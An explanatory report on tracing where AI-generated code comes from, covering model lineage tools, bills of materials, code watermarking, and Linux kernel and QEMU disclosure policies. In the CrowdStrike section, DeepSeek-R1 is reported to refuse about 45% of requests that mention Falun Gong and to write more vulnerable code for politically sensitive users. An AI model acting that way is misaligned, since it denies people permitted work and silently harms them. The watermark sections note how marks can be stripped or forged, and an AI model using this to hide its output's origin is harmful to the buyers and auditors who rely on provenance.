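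For example, when Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, the launch materials presented it as Cursor's own and didn't mention any other model. A developer named Fynn then intercepted a request from the product and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a Cursor executive confirmed the connection within hours.

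eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Moonshot described Cursor's use of Kimi as part of an authorised commercial partnership, through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model, which Cursor trained further on a large dataset of mostly code and then with reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

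Two months before the launch, Cursor had published Agent Trace, which has a field for the model that wrote each line. A record that correctly named Composer 2 in that field would not have shown a customer the model's connection to Kimi. A model's lineage can also change between versions. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor has since begun training new models from scratch.

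The "ancestors" field in CycloneDX could hold the missing information, but the supplier has to enter it. A company that leaves the base model out of its announcement may leave it out of its AIBOM too. AIBoMGen would record the starting model automatically because the developer has to upload it, but the platform can't yet link several AIBOMs into a full lineage.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Another approach is to compare the models themselves. Cisco, the networking company, has released a free tool called Model Provenance Kit that estimates whether two models share an origin. It first compares their architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of their layers. This takes milliseconds and can be enough to settle the matter. If not, the kit compares the weights using five measures:

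- **Relationships between tokens.** A token is a word or part of a word, and the model stores a list of numbers for each one. The kit compares how close the tokens are to one another in the two models. This pattern is specific to a training run and survives further training.
- **Sizes of the token values.** These partly reflect how often each word occurred in the training data.
- **Normalisation layers.** These small layers keep the numbers inside the model within a workable range, and they change little in later training.
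- **Energy across the layers.** The kit compares how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last.
- **Direct comparison of weights.** The kit treats matching sets of weights as arrows and computes the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the models were trained independently.

The kit combines the measures into a score between 0 and 1 and treats 0.70 or more as evidence of a shared origin. The score excludes how similarly the models divide text into tokens, because unrelated models often use the same method.

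Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs, and the kit got four of the 111 wrong. It recognised every model changed through ordinary further training or compression, including those released under a different company's name. Cisco says all four errors involved extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four.

The error rates in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* imply that Cisco's toolkit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. The false positive rate is therefore about 1.8%, which is low for a single comparison. But the toolkit can also check a model against a database of about 150 known models, and a search of that size would produce two or three false matches at the same rate. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on one error, and the true rate may be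 lower because Cisco chose difficult pairs. Even so, a match from a search doesn't prove a model's origin, though it is a reason to investigate.

The kit's main limitation is that it needs both models' weights. Kimi K2.5's weights are public, but Composer 2 runs on servers Cursor controls, so an outside customer couldn't have used the kit to discover the connection. Fynn found it because Cursor had left a revealing name in its network traffic. For closed models, customers depend on what the supplier discloses, on leaks like this one, or on an inspector with access to the weights.

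### What the law requires

The broadest legal duty to produce an SBOM comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which took effect in December 2024 and covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and serious security incidents. From 11 December 2027, they will also need a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least a product's top-level dependencies, the components it uses directly. The SBOM doesn't have to identify who or what wrote the product's code. Manufacturers must show the SBOM to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it.

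In 2022 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to have software suppliers sign forms confirming that they followed secure development practices. It withdrew that instruction in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs. Agencies can still ask for the form or require a software bill of materials (SBOM) in a contract. Separately, the law requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to include an SBOM when they apply for approval.

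Governments have also published guidance on what the lists should contain. In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from more than a dozen countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaces a US list from 2021. The G7 (2026) cybersecurity agencies, working with the European Commission, published separate minimum elements for AI in May.

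The AI guidance is voluntary, as Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out, although following it could help a company meet some of its duties under the EU's AI Act. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the guidance to change as the technology develops, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The G7 agencies caution that an AI SBOM is "not sufficient" on its own and recommend connecting it to tools that find and manage vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The guidance covers the transparency of AI systems, so a supplier of ordinary software that a model wrote could reasonably conclude that it doesn't apply.

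## The case for marking code so that its origin can be read from it

Contribution records and bills of materials are separate from the code they describe, so they can get lost on the way to the customer. A watermark is a pattern in the code itself, made up of choices that make little difference to a reader, such as which of two equivalent expressions the model uses. A detector can measure this pattern later. When a developer pastes a marked function from a chatbot into her editor, the mark comes with it, even if her tools record the function as her own work. Nobody between the model and the customer has to save, sign or pass on a separate record.

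Whoever runs the model still has to add the mark. But only a few companies run the leading models, while a system of records depends on every developer and supplier who handles the code. A detector can also calculate how likely the mark's pattern is to have occurred by chance, which nobody can do for a commit label.

*SWaRL* (2026) divides code watermarks into two kinds. Inference-based marks steer the model's choices while it writes, and rule-based marks replace parts of finished code with equivalent code.

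### The green-list method

Most inference-based marks build on a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, designed for ordinary text. A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The watermarking program changes these scores in four steps:

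1. It computes a number from the previous token and uses it to start a random number generator. The same token always gives the same number.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The share of green tokens, γ (gamma), is often one half.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus, δ (delta), to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks its next token using the new scores, and that token determines the next pair of lists.

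The bonus matters most when the model has several good options. If a green token and a red one each had a 50% chance of being picked, a bonus of 2 raises the green token's chance to 88%. If a red token had a 99% chance, the model still picks it at least 93% of the time with the same bonus.

The detector repeats the first two steps for each token in the text and counts the green ones. It doesn't need the model or the prompt, only the same way of dividing text into tokens and the rule that produces the lists. Someone who writes without knowing the lists should use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures the difference with this formula:

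z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens minus the expected number, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance variation.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 140 green ones. The expected number by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so z is 40 divided by 7.1, or about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a z above 4 as a match, which should occur by chance about three times in 100,000. In their tests on news-style passages of about 200 tokens, they detected 98.4% of the marked texts at this threshold.

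A 60-token function with 38 green tokens has a z-score of only about 2.1. Roughly one in 50 unmarked functions would score that high, so the result is inconclusive. The function would need 46 green tokens to pass the threshold.

With more code, the test can become conclusive. Ten such functions together have 380 green tokens out of 600, and z rises to 6.5. If those ten are mixed with 90 unmarked functions of the same length, z for the whole collection falls back to 2.1. A detector is therefore much better at recognising a program that a model mostly wrote than at finding a few generated functions in a large one.

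Repetition can also cause false positives. If a pair of tokens happens to count as green, code that repeats the pair many times will look marked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated sequence only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that the z-score is an approximation and produces more false positives than the formula predicts, so the error rate of a detector used as evidence should be measured on real unmarked code.

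### Why code is harder to mark than prose

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a line of code that adds up the numbers in a list. Once the line has begun, the rules of the language and common habit determine almost everything that follows, so a person and a model would probably write the same thing. Such text has low entropy, meaning the next token is easy to predict. The green-list bonus has little effect there, and a larger bonus can break the program.

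*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this. A model had written "return" and was about to write "sum", the correct function. But "sum" was on the red list and "mean" was on the green list, so the model wrote "mean" and the program failed. Code samples are also often short. The human-written solutions in three standard sets of programming problems average 57 tokens, close to the length of the inconclusive example above.

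Their method, SWEET, leaves predictable tokens alone. It adds the bonus only where the model's uncertainty is above a set threshold, and the detector counts only those positions. Lee and colleagues tested it on StarCoder, an open model for writing code, and set the detector to wrongly flag fewer than 5% of human-written samples. For each method they chose the settings that detected the most code while keeping about 90% of the unmarked model's success rate:

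| Problem set | Correct with no mark | Correct with green list | Detected with green list | Correct with SWEET | Detected with SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP (Python) | 37.8% | 34.5% | 17.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 38.4% |
| HumanEvalPack (C++) | 29.4% | 25.9% | 60.4% | 26.2% | 81.7% |
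| HumanEvalPack (Java) | 31.5% | 25.5% | 51.8% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

SWEET did better on every set except Java, where it detected less but kept more programs working. When the model wrote whole classes, which are much longer than single functions, SWEET detected 92%.

With this improvement, the detector has to run the model, or a smaller related model, to work out which tokens to count, and it works best with the original prompt. Generic prompts lowered the detection rate, although SWEET still beat the plain green list. An outsider can't run a closed model this way, so only its owner could check for the mark.

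Later methods use grammar to decide where to put the mark. In *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, Yu, Liu and Li (2026) give the bonus only to tokens that the programming language allows at that point, and double it for names and values, which leave more freedom than keywords. They compared seven methods in Python, Java and Go at a false positive rate of 1%, and theirs had the best balance of detection and working code in every test. SWEET's advantage over the plain green list disappeared on unedited code when the model used beam search, which develops several versions of an answer and keeps the most promising.

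### Code Acrostic

Models often explain their code in English, and the explanation is easier to mark than the code. In *CODE ACROSTIC*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that earlier methods relied heavily on this text. SWEET detected 87.2% of a model's answers to the HumanEval problems when they included explanations and comments, but only 16.5% from the code alone. Lee and colleagues used a different model and threshold, so their higher figure doesn't contradict this one. Still, a company that ships a program usually ships the code without the chatbot's explanation.

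Code Acrostic prepares a secret "cue list" before the model writes anything. It counts which tokens follow each token in a large collection of text, then lists the tokens that many different tokens can follow. In Python, for example, almost anything can follow "return", while an opening bracket nearly always follows "range". Code Acrostic then applies the green-list bonus only to the choice of token immediately after one on the cue list. The detector checks those same positions, so it needs the list but not the model.

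Code Acrostic's detection rate was 34.8% on code alone, about twice SWEET's, and 85.4% with explanations included. The share of correct programs fell from 53.1% to 51.2%, a difference of three problems out of 164. Differences this small may be noise, since SWEET appeared to improve the model by the same amount.

At a detection rate of 34.8%, the detector still misses almost two marked programs in three. Lin and colleagues don't report how often it wrongly flagged unmarked code at that threshold. It scored a marked program higher than an unmarked one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With stronger marks, detection peaked at 59%, apparently on code alone, but only 38% of the programs worked at that strength.

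### Multi-channel spread-spectrum marking

Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, mark code with a name after the model has finished writing it. To write "gpt4" into a file, their program turns each character into a 6-bit number, which gives 24 bits, and adds eight check bits. It then looks for code it can write in different forms that should do the same thing. A variable name can carry two bits because the program can write it in four styles, including num_val and NumVal. Eight kinds of expression can each carry one bit. For example, the program can write a comparison as a < b or b > a.

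A secret key determines which place carries which bit. A typical file of about 94 lines has 21 usable variables and 22 usable expressions, which together can carry 64 bits. The marked name needs only 32, so each bit appears about twice. The detector uses the key to find the places, takes a majority vote on each bit, and uses the check bits to fill in any bits that tie.

Choi and colleagues recovered the right name from all 1,750 unedited Python files in their test. They found no false positives when they checked the same files without a mark or with the wrong key. In theory, a given name should turn up by chance once in about 17 million files. The test alone can't confirm a rate that low, but it suggests the true rate is below about 0.2%.

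The evidence on correctness is much weaker. Choi and colleagues checked that every marked file was valid Python code, but not that the programs still gave the right answers. Their list of interchangeable forms includes a + b and b + a, which are equal for numbers but not for text, because Python joins text in the order given. A marked program could therefore pass their check and still contain a new fault. The changes are also visible, and a developer might change a name like NumVal because it doesn't match the rest of the project.

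This kind of mark also can't prove that a model wrote the code. People had written 1,250 of the 1,750 test files, and the program marked them just as well. If an agent changed five lines of a long file and then marked it, the mark would attribute every line to the model. The mark is more like a signature the provider hides in the file, so its accuracy depends on the provider marking only what its model wrote. A green-list mark affects only the tokens the model generates, but five lines would usually be too short for the test to detect it.

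### How many bits a model's name needs

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) calls the green-list mark "zero-bit" because it contains no message. A detector can show only whether the mark is present. If Anthropic and OpenAI used different keys, a match would also identify the company, but each company would need a separate key for each of its models to tell them apart.

A mark that contains a message can distinguish more models with a single key, and each additional bit doubles the number. Earlier marks for finished code had four bits, enough for 16 models. Giving each of the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face its own number would take 22 bits. Choi and colleagues' mark has 24 bits, which allow about 16.8 million combinations.

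Even so, 24 bits hold only four characters at six bits each. The model identifier in Cursor's Agent Trace example, "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", would need 144 bits. Short marks therefore require a public register that lists which model version each one stands for, and developers would have to keep it up to date.

More bits also make false matches rarer. A detector that reads four random bits from unmarked code will find any given model's number once in 16 attempts. But a longer message needs more code. The shortest files that Choi and colleagues marked averaged about 42 lines, so the 26 lines in Cursor's example might be too short to hold a name.

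### Keys, detectors and unmarked models

If an AI developer publishes the key for detecting its mark, any buyer can check a program, but anyone can also use the key to remove the mark or put it on code that the model didn't write. Under a ban on one company's models, a forged mark could make an innocent supplier appear to have violated the ban. Most proposals therefore keep the key secret and have buyers submit code to a detector that the developer runs.

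A buyer who wants to know whether any model wrote a program would then need access to every developer's detector. She would also have to send out source code that may be confidential, and she would have none to send if she received only a compiled program. Choi and colleagues propose a central service that holds all the keys, and estimate that it could test a file against the main providers' keys in under a second. They describe building it as a next step. The service would have to limit repeated checks, because someone with unlimited access could change a file one place at a time until the mark disappeared.

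As with Cisco's database of known models, a wider search produces more false matches. With 20 independent keys and a false positive rate of 1% for each, about 18% of unmarked files would match at least one. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, show that even at a much lower rate, most matches can be wrong when marked material is rare. In their example, one document in 1,000 has a mark, and the detector finds 90% of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Among a million documents, it would flag 900 correctly and 999 wrongly.

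Generated code is far more common than that, but code from one banned model might be rare in a particular supplier's work. A buyer enforcing a ban could also miss some of that code. Choi and colleagues tested STONE, a green-list method that leaves keywords and other syntax unmarked, and at a false positive rate of 1% it detected only 42.8% of unedited code. Editing can lower detection rates further. If the detector finds no mark, a person may have written the code, but the code may also be too short for detection or come from a model that adds no mark.

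Developers would have to maintain their keys and detectors for years. A new model may divide text into tokens differently, so a detector built for it may fail on older code. Phan and colleagues recommend recording which key, detector and model versions belong together, and how long each was in use. As long as a program remains in service, someone has to keep the old detector that can read its mark.

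Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a more basic problem because the green-list bonus is in the software that picks each token, not in the weights. Someone who runs the model on her own computer can use software without the bonus and skip any step that would mark the finished code. Researchers have tried training a mark into the weights instead, but Phan and colleagues warn that further training, or merging the model with another, can weaken that mark.

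### Which coding models mark their output

Choi and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no watermark in use could reliably attribute code to the model that produced it. None of these studies identifies a commercial coding model that watermarks the code it writes. Commit labels don't count as watermarks, because they aren't part of the code.

The experiments mostly used small open models, because researchers need control over how the model picks its tokens. StarCoder and the DeepSeek model that Lin and colleagues used solved between a third and about half of the HumanEval problems, far fewer than current coding models solve. A better model may be more certain of the right token, which would leave less room for a mark. These detection rates may therefore not hold for the models companies use today.

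Developers also have commercial reasons not to add marks. According to *SoK* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI built a text watermark for ChatGPT but decided against using it, partly because feedback suggested that people would use the service less. Dang and colleagues concluded that watermarks weren't ready for real products because they made the models' output worse. Watermarks can also slow a model down. Yu and colleagues measured a delay of about 4% per token for the plain green list, 14% for their own method and 21% for SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark. Developers take on these drawbacks, while customers and auditors get most of the benefit. A company that adds a mark when its competitors don't may lose users to them, which is an argument for requiring marks by law.

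### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*.

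Source code appears to fall outside this duty. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) dates the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 to 20 July 2026. Paragraph 64 of a draft exempted source code, according to Conventus Law, which calls the exemption sensible because generating code is the main purpose of tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot. According to the law firm William Fry, the guidelines' reasoning is that source code is a technical output, not content for people that could mislead them.

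Both publications expect the exemption to cover comments inside the code but not separate text, such as a user guide or an explanation of how the program works. A coding agent that writes a program and its manual in one session might therefore have to mark the manual but not the program. William Fry warns that the boundary is still uncertain and that providers shouldn't assume a blanket exemption. The guidelines are also not binding, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

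The European Commission also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, and a narrow exemption covers some systems whose output businesses use among themselves or in industry.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, explains how providers can meet the duty. Tech Policy Press reports that it doesn't prescribe a single marking technique. For text, it includes hidden watermarks, with a dividing line at 200 tokens, according to PPC Land. That is more than three times the average length of the programming solutions that Lee and colleagues examined, so a similar line for code would separate most short functions from longer files.

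Article 50(2) requires output to be detectable as artificial, and a zero-bit mark can make it so without identifying the model. Extending the article to code would therefore not be enough for a buyer who needs to exclude one company's models. That buyer would also need a mark that identifies the company or the model, and access to a detector that can read it.

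## The case for judging the product and the person who signs for it

Contribution records, model lists and watermarks all depend on someone choosing to leave a trace, and much code has none. Some developers would therefore stop asking where code came from. They would hold a named person responsible for each piece of work and require it to pass the same tests, whoever or whatever produced it.

They argue first that it is hard to establish where code came from. Detectors miss short or edited functions, developers often leave out commit labels, and trade associations have said that code from Claude often can't be identified. A rule based on origin therefore mostly affects people who are honest about using a model. If disclosure brings slower or harsher review, the rule also gives them a reason not to disclose.

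Even a reliable way to identify AI contributions might not be very useful. Suppose two developers submit the same forty-line fix, one typed by hand and the other generated by a model. Both have the same faults, and a reviewer who learns which one was generated still doesn't know whether the fix works. Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, asks whether being able to identify AI patches (proposed changes to a program) matters if a project really cares about their quality. A model's name is a poor guide to quality because the same model can produce good or bad code depending on the prompt and the person directing it.

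### The Developer Certificate of Origin

Open-source projects had a way to bind the person long before coding agents existed. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, adopted the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin* (DCO) in 2004, after the company SCO had claimed in court that Linux contained its code. A developer accepts the certificate by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with her name and email address to the commit message. She thereby certifies that at least one of these statements is true:

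- (a) She created the contribution, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the licence given in the file.
- (b) It is based on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence allows her to submit it with any changes she made.
- (c) Someone who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave it to her directly, and she hasn't changed it.

She also agrees that the project may keep a public record of the contribution and her sign-off indefinitely. Clause (c) allows sign-offs to form a chain. QEMU's *Code provenance*, for example, requires someone who sends in another person's patch to add her own sign-off below the author's.

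The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) doesn't cover quality. A sign-off isn't a digital signature either, so it is as easy to fake as any other commit label. The DCO is also a statement about origin, even though people who think origin is irrelevant rely on it. The signer vouches that the code came from a source that lets her submit it. With generated code she may not know this, because she can't see which training examples shaped a function. Projects disagree about whether she can honestly sign for such code.

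### What the Linux kernel requires

The Linux kernel's developers decided that contributors can submit AI-generated code as long as they take responsibility for it. Under the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, as it stood in September 2026, an AI agent must not add a sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person submitting the patch must review all the generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, and add their own sign-off.

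The document also has a procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant must try to write a reproducer, a test that makes the fault happen, and must stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It then writes a fix, confirms that the fix works, and reports anything it couldn't build or test. Only a person may send anything to the maintainers, the developers who decide which patches to accept.

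The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply when a tool wrote a meaningful part of a contribution, but not when it only corrected spelling or completed a variable name. Contributors should explain which tools they used, which parts the tools affected, what the prompts were and how they tested the result. They must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. A maintainer can treat generated work like any other, demand extra tests, give it a lower priority or reject it. Contributors should expect more scrutiny when a tool generated more of the work. The kernel's rules therefore treat origin as relevant, mainly in deciding how closely to review a contribution.

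### The short life of the "Assisted-by" label

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, never wanted special rules for AI. Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, quotes him as saying in November 2025 that AI was "just another tool". Lorenzo Stoakes, another kernel developer, called that position silly because it implied that the kernel was immune to the flood of poor AI patches. Torvalds (2026) replied on the kernel's mailing list that people who send such patches "aren't going to document their patches as such", so documentation could only guide developers who meant well.

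The kernel's developers still adopted a label, which originally named the agent and the model version, as in "Claude:claude-3-opus". On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* complained that the label turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. He would have preferred to end disclosure altogether, but offered "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model) as a compromise.

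Other maintainers disagreed about whether any label was useful. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) wanted to keep the label because it already helped with many patches in his parts of the kernel, and said that if contributors lied, "that's on them". Hildenbrand (2026) couldn't tell whether someone had used a model when the label was missing, or how they had used it when the label was there. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated Brauner's shorter version and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the labels from patches. The September rules contain the shorter version. A defence contractor who needs to keep Claude's work out of a product can learn from such a label that a model was used, but not which one.

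Maintainers decided to drop the shorter label too after only a few months. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that about 30 leading developers agreed to drop it at a meeting in Prague on 8 October. About 10% of the changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle up to its seventh test release had the label (1,884 of 18,533). Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. Not every patch from those contributors would involve a model, but the gap is so wide that a missing label is very weak evidence that a patch was written without one. Some contributors left the label off because they hadn't read the rule, and others because they feared a backlash.

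Sasha Levin posted a patch to remove the requirement the next day. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), even Kroah-Hartman now supported removal, but the maintainers had not merged the patch by 16 October. Laurent Pinchart argued that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds answered sarcastically that the project might as well forbid compilers, and said he simply expected contributors to understand what they were doing.

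Maintainers still want to know how people made a patch, and the meeting suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. This helps the reviewer but not the customer, because a manufacturer that copies the kernel's Git repository doesn't get the cover letters. Someone investigating a particular patch could still look for them in the public mailing list archives. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily be able to tell whether generated code caused them. The loss is real but smaller than it sounds, because labels on 10% of the changes couldn't have settled the question for the rest.

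### Projects that refuse AI contributions

In April 2024, Gentoo, a version of Linux whose users build most of their software from source code, banned contributions made with the help of language models. Its council cited copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another operating system, presumes that generated code is legally "tainted" and requires written approval for it. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code, says yes to Copilot* still contrasted both bans with the kernel's policy. Zig's ban, described earlier, is meant to help train newcomers.

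QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, adopted its ban in June 2025 for a narrower legal reason. The message proposing it, *docs*, argues that the law on generated code is too unsettled for a contributor to credibly claim to comply with clause (b) or (c) of the DCO. QEMU would therefore decline any contribution its maintainers believed included AI-generated content. Developers could still use AI for research or debugging if they wrote the patch themselves.

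Soon after the ban, in September 2025, Bonzini, in *[PATCH] docs/code-provenance*, proposed an exception for mechanical changes, where the creative part is deciding what to change, not how to write it. In a related change, *docs/code-provenance*, he invited contributors to explain what they wanted to use AI for and agree with the project on why they could honestly sign the DCO. He admitted that such an agreement wouldn't solve the copyright problem and would only mean that QEMU was comfortable with the contributor's argument.

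QEMU appears to have dropped its general ban. Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions* describes a proposal from May 2026 under which contributors would label patches with what they used AI for, such as "AI-used-for: code (refactoring)". They wouldn't have to name the model, but they would have to sign for the whole patch. A later posting, *QEMU relaxes policy on AI-generated contributions*, shows new policy text without the blanket refusal, which suggests that the project accepted some version of the proposal. If so, QEMU's position is now close to the kernel's, although it started from the opposite one.

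All these bans depend on contributors telling the truth. QEMU's wording didn't require proof, so a maintainer could reject a patch on suspicion, but a developer who had written every line herself would have had no good way to prove it. A ban can still help a project that is mainly worried about copyright. It keeps honest contributors from submitting generated code, and if someone lies, the project can show that it tried to keep such code out. A ban is much less useful against bad code because, as Torvalds argued, the people who send the worst patches are the least likely to obey it.

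### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The main objection to ignoring origin is that a model may have weaknesses of its own, which ordinary tests could miss. The security company CrowdStrike published evidence of one in November 2025. Its researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and ran it directly to avoid the filters on DeepSeek's own service. They gave it 30,250 prompts containing programming tasks, with and without details about who wanted the software. Some of these details were ones the Chinese government would probably consider politically sensitive.

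When the prompt included no such details, 19% of the model's programs had severe vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the work was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike reports increases of up to 50% relative to the baseline. In the Tibet example, the relative increase was about 43%, or roughly eight more vulnerable programs in every 100.

In another test, the app that the model wrote for a Uyghur community group didn't check who was logged in, while a similar request for a football fan club produced an app with milder flaws. The model also refused about 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

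This is good evidence that a model's training can affect the security of its code in ways a customer wouldn't guess. The sensitive words were in the prompt and were irrelevant to the programming task, so a reviewer who saw only the finished code might not know that anything had made a flaw more likely. Standard coding tests wouldn't reveal the pattern either, because they don't mention Tibet.

The study doesn't show that DeepSeek sabotaged anyone. CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that the company had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that training it to follow the Chinese government's line had an unintended side effect. The results come from one model, so other Chinese models and later DeepSeek models may behave differently. The researchers also didn't measure how many of the flaws a competent review would have caught. Reviewers and scanning programs already look for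 many of them, such as passwords stored without proper protection.

### How far stronger review answers the objection

Supporters of judging the product reply that projects should review all code more strictly, whatever wrote it. CrowdStrike's numbers partly support this. Most of the vulnerable programs would have been there anyway, since the rate was already 19% without any sensitive words in the prompt. Suppose a review catches 80% of vulnerable programs. For every 100 programs written, about four vulnerable ones would then get through from the ordinary prompts and about five from the Tibet prompt. Catching 86% of those from the Tibet prompt would remove the difference, so for an effect of this size, a somewhat better review is more useful than knowing the model's name.

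That calculation assumes that reviewers find the model's peculiar flaws as easily as any others, and that they have time to look. The first assumption could fail if a model introduced a subtle flaw that no scanner recognises. Torvalds's own work shows how an expert can miss a subtle flaw. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) recounts how he directed Claude Code to write a change, with tests, that speeds up many processors reading the same file. He ran the speed measurements himself. Other kernel experts then found a race condition, a fault that occurs only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. They didn't need a label to find it, but most software never gets that kind of attention.

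The second assumption is becoming harder to defend. The Linux 7.3 cycle had a record 18,533 changes, and Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported in November that AI-written fixes made up most of the latest work on the kernel. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read the million lines that the Bun port added in 11 days. Sumner and the Claude reviewers both missed the port's known regressions.

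A rule that someone must understand and defend every line is therefore realistic for a forty-line kernel patch, but not for a million-line port. The person who signs for the port is mostly vouching for the process and the tests. If reviewers can read only part of the code, knowing where each part came from helps them decide what to read first. That information is also useful after release. When researchers discover that a model tends to make a particular mistake, stricter review can protect future work, but a company with no record of which model it used has to search everything it has already shipped.

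Projects can use AI to review more code. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the kernel now does this. AI review may help projects keep up with the volume of code more than any label would. But a model reviewing its own code may miss the same flaws it missed when writing it, so a careful project would choose a reviewing model from a different developer. To do that, the project has to know which model wrote the code.

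## How complete and how truthful contribution records are

Counting labels shows only how much AI use developers recorded. To work out what share of their AI use that was, a researcher needs separate evidence of the total.

### A company with two sources of evidence

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, could check pull requests against logs of agent sessions because he leads the three-person engineering team he studied, at Bashi AI, a London financial software startup. The company merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, including 63 from a bot that updates dependencies. Among the other 723 pull requests, 229 had a commit label or another marker that named an agent. Another 428 came from Manji's own account without a marker. He had saved session logs for 342 of these, and the logs showed that an agent had opened 330.

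If the rest of the 428 were similar, agents took part in about 657 pull requests, and about 35% of those had a marker. The true share may be slightly lower, because the other two engineers also used agents and opened 66 pull requests without markers.

The rate also varied widely within the team. The two engineers' accounts had markers on 170 of 236 pull requests (72%), compared with 59 of 487 (12%) for Manji's. All of Manji's sessions ran Claude Code, but only some added a label. This is one small company studying itself, so other companies' rates may be very different. Still, it shows that a team can use an agent that can label its work and have labels on only a minority of that work.

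### What public repositories show

Researchers who study public projects usually have only the traces that AI use leaves in them. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, searched 14,785 GitHub projects in February 2024 for mentions of ChatGPT or Copilot in commit messages, code comments and documentation. After checking 3,004 matches by hand, they kept 1,292 in which developers acknowledged or discussed using the tools to generate content. These came from 156 projects, about 1% of the sample, and one project accounted for 1,000 of them because its developers had reused Copilot's pull request descriptions as commit messages. The data predate most coding agents, so they are useful mainly as a baseline.

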